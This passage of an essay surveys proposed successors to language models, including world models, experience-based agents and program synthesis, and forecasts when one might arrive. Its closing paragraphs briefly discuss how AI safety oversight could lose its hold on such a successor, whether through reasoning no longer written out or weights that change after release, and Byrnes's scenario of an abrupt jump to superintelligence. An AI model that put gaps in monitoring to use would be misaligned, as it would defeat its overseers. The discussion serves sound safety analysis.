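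The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second predictor, which forecasts how the description will change after a given movement. To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system generates 800 movements, keeps those whose forecasts come closest to the photograph, and tries variations on them for ten rounds. The robot makes the best movement, looks again and repeats the process.

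This resembles how a teenager learns to drive, with long observation followed by a few dozen hours of practice. But a million hours is more than ten times as long as a teenager has been awake, and the resulting skill is moving a cup or a box.

The table compares the model with Octo, a system that converts images directly into movements. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts in two laboratories that neither system had trained in.

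| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing objects than at grasping them, even though picking up an object requires grasping it. The exact success rates are therefore probably due partly to the set-up or to chance. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

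Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels, but it provides little evidence about large language models, because neither Cosmos nor Octo is one.

A test on kitchen videos comes closer. Each system gets five guesses at which action will begin one second later. V-JEPA 2, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 39.7%, while PlausiVL, a 2024 system that uses a language model and has 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. Frontier language models of 2026 might do much better than PlausiVL.

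V-JEPA 2 needed intermediate photographs for the longer tasks. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed that requirement. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and gave them only a photograph of the final state. The prediction error followed this formula:

L = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the computing power used for training, E is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and the other letters are constants. If γ were zero, this would be an ordinary power law like those for language models. A nonzero γ lets the rate of improvement change as C grows.

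In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 operations could complete the object-handling tasks by planning. On the real robot, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper too early and dropped the object. Training Grok 4 took about 50,000 times as many operations as the 10^22 threshold, so robotic world models may be near the start of their own curve. They may also run short of data much sooner than language models, since the 23 public collections that Zholus and colleagues combined contained only 15,022 hours of video.

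Both Meta systems use transformers, even though LeCun blames the architecture of language models. JEPA changes what the network predicts and the data it learns from. These systems also lack persistent memory. RoboJEPA looks back at most eight time steps in each layer, and its weights do not change during use.

LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, lists persistent memory, reasoning and planning among its aims but has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product in three months. The best public evidence for LeCun's idea so far comes from Meta, his former employer.

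Other researchers are already combining world models with systems that follow instructions. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a world model to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and written commands and produces movements. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes several systems that learn to predict future images as well as actions. One of them, Fast-WAM, uses its world model only during training, where predicting images improves what the network learns.

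### Learning from experience

Sutton objects to AI learning from people at all. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own actions. They base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which, according to Sequoia Capital, holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

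No map can show a delivery driver in a large city every future roadwork, parked lorry and school event. A small model that adjusts to this morning's traffic could choose better routes than a much larger one trained on last year's traffic. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", and a simulated city would leave out most of what makes the real one hard to navigate.

The hypothesis is persuasive for traffic but less so for arithmetic or grammar, which a model can learn once. It also doesn't show that a model has to update its weights to adapt. A language model that reads a new traffic report each morning adapts too, though only as far as its notes and retrieval allow.

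Sutton's design is called OaK, for options and knowledge. An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps, such as walking to the kitchen. 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, explains that the agent builds a world model and uses options to predict the long-term results of its behaviour. In outline, it chooses the option with the highest value of:

r + γ^k × V(s′)

r is the reward the agent expects along the way, k is the number of steps the option takes, and V(s′) is how good the agent's situation will be at the end. The constant γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Planning a trip from five or six options takes far fewer calculations than planning every step.

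The agent is also supposed to invent its own options. It picks out something in its experience that seems important, sets itself the goal of bringing it about, learns how to do so, and keeps the option if it helps with planning. If this worked in a rich environment, it would address the search for goals, where language models have the weakest record. But OaK is still mostly a plan. Continual backpropagation, the best-known result from Sutton's group, keeps a network able to learn but does not choose goals for it.

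Oak Lab has no published system to compare with language models. Sutton says in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* that current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas". The lab wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, whereas a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700. Sutton has also argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with that argument, although Lean, not Claude, did the final checking.

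David Silver, another of Sutton's former students, has a stronger record. He worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero at DeepMind before he left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that he aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." He thinks language models are limited because they learn from human knowledge.

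AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, is the best evidence for his approach. It started with random moves in the board game Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned partly from human games. General-purpose language models were still far worse than this at board games in 2025. When OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for such models that August, Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, roughly 1,000 points below a master's.

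But AlphaGo Zero did not learn efficiently. A professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000 games, and the program needed about 67 times as many. It could play that many because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner from the rules. Silver and Sutton suggested in a 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that agents could instead use measurements from the world as rewards, such as a user's exam results or heart rate. Such measurements may take months to arrive, and no agent can collect millions of them from one student.

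### Program synthesis and symbolic rules

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its existing knowledge. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to pursue program synthesis, in which a system learns by writing a short program that fits the examples it has been given.

Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of grids, and in each pair the second grid is a mirror image of the first with the red cells turned blue. Three examples are far too few to train a large network from scratch, but a program that mirrors the grid and then recolours it reproduces all three and can then be run on a new grid. Finding that program is hard because 100 basic operations can form 10 billion different five-step programs. If a neural network narrows each step to the five most likely operations, only 3,125 programs remain.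 Chollet also wants the system to save useful pieces of program in a library, which would let it add a skill without overwriting others.

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the examples. He solved 50% of a public set, compared with fewer than 10% when the same model answered directly. Program synthesis therefore did much better than a language model alone, but Greenblatt's method still needed a language model to write the programs.

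Developers have since adopted much of the idea. Examples include AlphaEvolve and the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for its maze game. It remains unclear whether Chollet's library can accumulate skills better than a language model with a folder of saved code.

Gary Marcus wants a broader combination of neural networks and explicit symbols, known as neurosymbolic AI. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A person would have inferred the rule "output equals input", and a program could state it in one line. Marcus concluded that networks need variables and rules that apply to cases unlike their training data.

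The best-known success of this approach is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model suggests a new line or point to add to a diagram, and a rule-based engine derives everything that follows. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the previous best program solved 10 and GPT-4 solved none. That advantage was gone by July 2025, when language models from Google and OpenAI, working in ordinary language, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved its geometry problem.

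Marcus can still claim some credit, because many language models now run code or, as in the Riemann proof, use a proof checker. He thinks such tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI, while others see a language model that has learned to use a computer. Both sides can accept that the combination works better than the model alone, so they disagree mostly about what counts as a new paradigm.

### Brain-like learning

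Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects the successor to resemble the brain more in how it learns than in its anatomy. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he estimates that about 96% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and sends the learning part signals about how well things are going.

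In his account, the cortex builds a world model and uses it to propose thoughts and plans. Other circuits predict how rewarding each plan will be, and the innate part corrects these predictions when the results come in. The brain keeps a plan that seems promising and otherwise moves on to the next. It never stops learning, and a person can learn from a plan just by thinking it through.

Byrnes thinks pretraining works quite differently from human learning. A language model that reads what people write in a certain situation learns to write the same thing, whereas a person who hears someone speak learns to expect those words, but whether they say them depends on what they want. People also developed language, mathematics and technology without an earlier civilisation to copy, and he doubts that language models trained without human text could do the same.

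Some biological evidence supports part of this picture. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it. But engineers have had that algorithm for decades, so it can't fully explain why people learn so quickly. Byrnes thinks the other parts are still undiscovered, which is one reason he expects a sudden jump when someone finds them. Nobody has built his system, so the brain is the only working example, and nobody can yet test his account on a benchmark.

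### The builders of reasoning models

Jerry Tworek led the work on o1 and o3 at OpenAI and once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for AGI. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he changed his mind because researchers were designing training tasks and tests around the same skills, and although scores kept rising, the models remained unreliable on vague or changing problems outside the laboratory.

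Tworek doesn't think reinforcement learning covers every kind of learning from experience. Someone practising football kicks a ball, sees where it goes and adjusts, but someone learning mathematics may read a definition and think about it until it connects with other ideas, with no reward and no repeated attempts. He wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture by training a model to update itself from a few examples without forgetting what it already knows.

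Anil objects that a transformer can make only a limited number of calculations in sequence, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred. A reasoning model gets around this limit by writing out its thoughts, since each new token allows another pass. Anil considers this a patch, and one that takes a lot of compute. It also carries little information from one pass to the next, because results from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits.

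Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model, published in 2025, repeatedly runs a two-layer network with 7 million parameters on its own draft answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, compared with 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could only solve the kinds of puzzle it had trained on. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI reported 95% for a language model a year later.

Core Automation has not published a comparable result. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) mentions unconfirmed talk on social media that Core Automation's systems might need a hundredth of the data. Tworek and Anil don't insist on discarding the transformer, and Anil says a new architecture is worthless if it can't run efficiently on real chips.

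### How much money the alternatives have

Investors have put large sums into these ideas without waiting for products. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Financial Express reports that World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's world-model company, raised $1 billion. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion and is worth $5.1 billion, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*. In January, Core Automation was seeking $500 million to $1 billion.

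The three completed rounds come to about $3.1 billion, less than half of 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. That is enough for serious research, but not for a training run on the scale of the largest language models. The investments reflect the founders' reputations more than results, since most of the companies have not shown a system.

### What each proposal would replace

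The table sorts the proposals by what they would change.

| Proposal | Architecture | Training signal | Data | Could language models absorb it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Keeps the transformer | Replaced | Video and robot records | Yes, as an extra training goal |
| Oak Lab | Replaced | Replaced | The agent's own experience | Only in part |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Could keep the transformer | Replaced | The agent's own experience | The training method, but not the start without human data |
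| Program synthesis | Partly replaced by programs | Programs must fit the examples | A few examples per task | Mostly, through code |
| Neurosymbolic AI | Adds symbolic parts | Mostly unchanged | Adds rules and facts | Mostly, as tools |
| Byrnes's brain-like learning | Replaced | Replaced | The agent's own experience | No |
| Core Automation | Changed | Changed | Adds experience during use | Probably, if it works on a transformer |

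Only Oak Lab and Byrnes would replace all three. Developers can add a tool or a new training goal to a model already trained on web text, and have strong reasons to if it helps. Continual learning is harder to add because of forgetting and the cost of keeping separate weights for each user, but neither problem requires developers to stop training on human text.

A proposal that developers absorb in this way could still start a new curve. Reasoning started one without a new kind of network, and people still call the resulting systems language models. The next change might arrive in a new version of GPT or Claude, even if the idea came from one of the start-ups.

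Silver's and Sutton's plans are harder to absorb into large language models because they treat dependence on human knowledge as a handicap. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, showed that it can be one by overtaking a program that had started from them. But Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and nobody has yet repeated the result on a problem that has neither.

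## How soon a successor could arrive and where its curve would begin

To estimate when a successor to language models might arrive, Scott Alexander also uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The rule is useful here because it doesn't require results from the companies working on a successor, most of which have published none.

### The arithmetic of Lindy's law

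Astral Codex Ten explains the rule with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt within the hour, but would be astonished if the first did.

The reasoning assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in all. If the observer comes upon it at random, the share of its life that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within another t years if L is less than T + t, which means that T/L is more than T/(T + t). The chance of that is:

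1 − T/(T + t)

The formula gives a 22% chance that the AI trend since 2019 ends within two years. The trend's median remaining life is seven years, which Alexander mistakenly calls the average. The average is infinite because the formula assigns so much probability to very long waits.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the rule to inventions. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally important invention within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. An invention as important as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years. The article adds that people who expect language models to reach human-level AI often give similar dates, so needing a new paradigm is little reason to relax.

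The table extends the calculation to the other steps on his list.

| Last comparable step | Years elapsed | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% | 2085 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% | 2042 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% | 2030 |
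| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% | 2028 |

The estimated chance of a successor within three years ranges from 5% to 60%, depending on how large a change the forecaster thinks AI needs. LeCun, Marcus and the companies disagree about how large that change must be, and Lindy's law can't resolve that disagreement.

The rule is also unsound when the observer's timing is not random. People ask how long AI progress will last because it is going fast, so they are more likely to ask during a boom than at a typical moment. Knowledge of the process should take precedence over the rule, as Alexander accepts. Someone who knows how an infection spreads can forecast an epidemic better than someone who knows only when it began.

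Another way to estimate the chance of a successor is from how often similar inventions have arrived. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that the time between advances stays roughly constant. If inventions like the transformer arrive at random about once every nine years, the chance of one within three years is 1 − exp(−3/9), or 28%, close to Lindy's 25%. But if none has arrived by 2035, Lindy's law will give only 14% for the following three years, while the constant rate will still give 28%. Alexander treats Lindy's dates as an upper bound because he expects AI to help find new ideas.

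### Slower estimates from computing power

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding a company to automate all work, gave much later dates in a 2025 interview with Patel. They based their estimates on how many major abilities AI still lacks and how much computing power each will take. Besiroglu counted roughly three that had emerged over the previous ten years: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including code and mathematics. The computing power used in training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over that time, so each ability had taken about three years and a thousandfold increase in computing power.

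He suggested that AI might still lack coherence over long periods, independent action, and a full understanding of images and other media. If each of these three abilities took a thousandfold increase in computing power, as before, all three would take a billionfold increase. Besiroglu thought that computing power could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for one more ability, perhaps slightly more.

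Patel objected that reasoning had taken only a small fraction of total computing power. Besiroglu replied that it looked easy only because so much was already in place. In 2015, someone trying to build a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of text. This suggests that the computing power and data needed for a new ability depend on how much of the existing system a developer can keep. A successor built on language models could need little more of either, while one that starts from scratch might need a great deal.

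*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all work that people can do remotely, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. Erdil estimates that remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year in wages. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past rate, but he expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

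Erdil also compares computers with human brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that require independent research. He therefore expects AI to need about as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy 10^26 operations per second, roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains if each performs 10^15. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 per brain, which would make the two capacities about equal.

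These dates are for automating all remote work, so a successor could arrive well before them. By using computing power more efficiently, it could also bring that automation sooner than forecast. Some of the evidence has also changed since 2025, when Erdil thought AI was very far from playing a newly released computer game it knew nothing about, and Besiroglu said that an AI finishing one would substantially change his view. AI models can now win small games with hidden rules, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but commercial games are longer and much more complicated.

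### From invention to full use

An invention can take years to change the frontier after it is published. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, its first great commercial success. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which developers have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he expects any leading company willing to bet on it to supply enough computing power quickly.

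The history of reasoning models supports him. Ten months after OpenAI released o1-preview, xAI was using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, by Ord's estimate. The new technique reached full scale so quickly because it used the same networks and chips as before, and much of the same software.

A different kind of network would take longer. The robotic world models that Zholus and colleagues trained became useful at about 10^22 training operations, and Grok 4 used 50,000 times as many. Closing that gap would take 6.7 years if developers had to wait for computing power to grow fivefold a year. Today's data centres are already large enough, but developers would still want to test the method at intermediate sizes. Five four-month runs, each up to ten times the size of the last, would take 20 months.

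Besides chips, training mistakes and slow feedback could delay a new method. Developers scaled transformers for years before Hoffmann and colleagues showed that they were using too little text for the size of their models. They would probably make similar mistakes with a new method. An agent that learns from its own actions also needs time to act and see the results. If it tutors students, for example, it may have to wait for their exam results, and a larger data centre wouldn't shorten that wait.

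The delay between invention and full use has a large effect on near-term forecasts. Under Lindy's law, the chance that an invention like the transformer arrives within five years is 36%. If full use takes another two years, the invention has to arrive within three years to be in full use within five, and the chance falls to 25%. If the delay is five years, a successor could be in full use within five years only if someone has already invented it. That is possible, because several current candidates are years old.

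### Whether AI will speed up the search

AI companies already give a lot of research work to their own models. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most used about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes.

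METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled comes closer to measuring speed. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Zvi reports Anthropic's estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

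Workers' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

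Even if the staff were right, their company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose one part of the work takes 55% of the time. If AI made that part 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double. Making that part instantaneous would raise the pace only to 2.2 times the original, because the other 45% would still take as long as before.

The strongest evidence against acceleration is a randomised trial in which AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models speed such programmers up, probably by more than the data show. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Others now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task. METR therefore no longer considers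 this kind of trial reliable.

Other sceptics accept that AI helps improve AI but doubt that this feedback loop will sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. In a simple version of the loop, each improvement produces a further improvement r times as large, and the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original. Growth sustains itself only when r reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2, which would mean that AI adds only 11% to 25% to progress. METR's later estimate implies a larger effect, though at one company and on tasks with clear answers.

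*Iron Makes Iron*, from an OpenAI employee's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, adds that some critics of METR's study attribute Anthropic's progress to fast-growing spending on computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training runs, but companies also use chips for experiments. Erdil expects the need for such experiments to limit AI researchers, since many important methods show their value only at large scale. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a similar problem with data. AI can generate and check its own mathematics problems, but it will probably need a new paradigm before it can learn efficiently from scarce data. If so, a shortage of data could slow the systems that companies hope will find that paradigm.

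Infobae also reports that METR saw no important obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. But continued progress with present methods would not show that AI can replace them with new ones. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

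Charlie O'Neill told Patel in September that this could bring progress to a halt. In 张's account of the conversation, O'Neill compares language models to Moore's law, since both needed a series of inventions to keep improving steadily. If steady progress now requires another invention, he is not sure that models trained with current methods can find it. He is more worried about a successor that abandons neural networks than about one that adds something to them.

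Patel asked why the next invention should be harder than everything researchers have found since 2012. O'Neill answered that anyone who knew why would almost know how to make the invention. Patel compared AI research to computer chess, where ratings rose steadily for decades but results against people changed abruptly once programs passed the best players. AI systems doing research might look unimpressive until shortly before they overtake human researchers.

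By November, Patel had a more detailed reply. He thinks current AI is very good at combining known ideas and testing them persistently, and that AI progress depends heavily on such work. His friend Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

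Douglas's example shows that a major invention can consist largely of existing parts, but it is easier to see which parts mattered in hindsight. The example is also a network design, and researchers can compare network designs by measuring prediction error. O'Neill's example was the choice to predict text, and researchers had no similar measure for comparing that goal with others. AI may therefore be better at finding a successor to the transformer than at finding a new training goal.

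The three researchers in the September conversation disagreed about the timing too. Schulman and Millidge thought AI could make AI researchers ten times as productive within about two years. O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because his own slowest task is absorbing results and choosing the next experiment.

Faster research would also raise the Lindy estimate. If AI doubled the speed of the search, the next three years would contain six years of research at the old pace. The chance of another invention like the transformer would rise from 25% to 6/15, or 40%. If O'Neill is right that AI can't help with this kind of search, the chance stays at 25%. People could still find the successor, but progress might be flat while they looked.

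### Where the new curve would begin

Suppose the best language models stop improving at 100 on some scale of ability, just as a successor appears. The table shows the best level available under three assumptions about the successor.

| Successor | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 10 and doubles every six months | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Starts at 100 and doubles every year | 141 | 200 | 400 |
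| Starts at 1 and doubles every month | 100 | 4,096 | 17 million |

New technologies have often performed worse at first than the ones they replaced, as Foster described. The robot world models and most of the other candidates are now at this stage. A successor that starts at 10 takes about 20 months to catch up, so a forecast that extends the earlier growth of language models would be too high for some time after they stall. Researchers who followed the successor's results would expect it to catch up.

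Alexander expects the new curve to start where language models stop and to rise at the same rate. If so, extending today's trend would give roughly the right answer even though the method had changed. Reasoning models are a partial precedent. They started above existing language models because they were built on them, but Epoch AI estimates that progress then became almost twice as fast instead of continuing at the old rate.

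Steven Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* defends a version of an old scenario in which a small team with little computing power takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He thinks very little research separates a brain-like system that seems irrelevant from one that far surpasses people.

The brain gives some support for the claim about computing power. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, as Erdil estimates, a 16-year-old's has performed about 3 × 10^23 while awake. Training Grok 4 took more than a thousand times as many. A method that learned as efficiently as a brain could therefore produce large gains on existing chips. But the estimate of the brain's speed is very uncertain, and the first version of a new method is rarely efficient.

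One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, but these are weak precedents for AI because neither had thousands of well-funded researchers looking for it. A commenter on the essay replies that Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress applies to any paradigm. In that argument, before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to attract money and competitors.

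If Byrnes is right, today's trends give almost no information about what comes after language models. In the table, the system that starts at 1 reaches only 64 after six months, so a chart of the best results would still be flat. Six months later it would be about 40 times as capable as any language model. Forecasters would have to watch how fast small, unimpressive systems improve, as well as which system holds the record.

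Where the curve begins also affects how much current safety work will remain useful, because much of that work relies on features of language models. Researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and they test a model before release, assuming its weights will not change afterwards. A successor built on language models might keep the written reasoning, but if it learned during use, developers would have to keep testing it. A system that planned in abstract representations, as JEPA does, would leave no written reasoning to read.

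A successor that began well below language models would give safety researchers time to study weak versions and develop new methods. On Alexander's view, they might have only the few months in which companies switch to the new paradigm. In Byrnes's scenario, they would have hardly any time after the system became impressive, so they would have to do most of the work before then. In a 2026 interview on Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes warned that the next kind of AI may not be as friendly as today's models seem. He said a brain-like system would act on what its rewards had taught it to want rather than imitate people. Secure computers, restricted network access and outside inspection depend less on how a system thinks, so they would carry over more easily to a successor if its builders used them.
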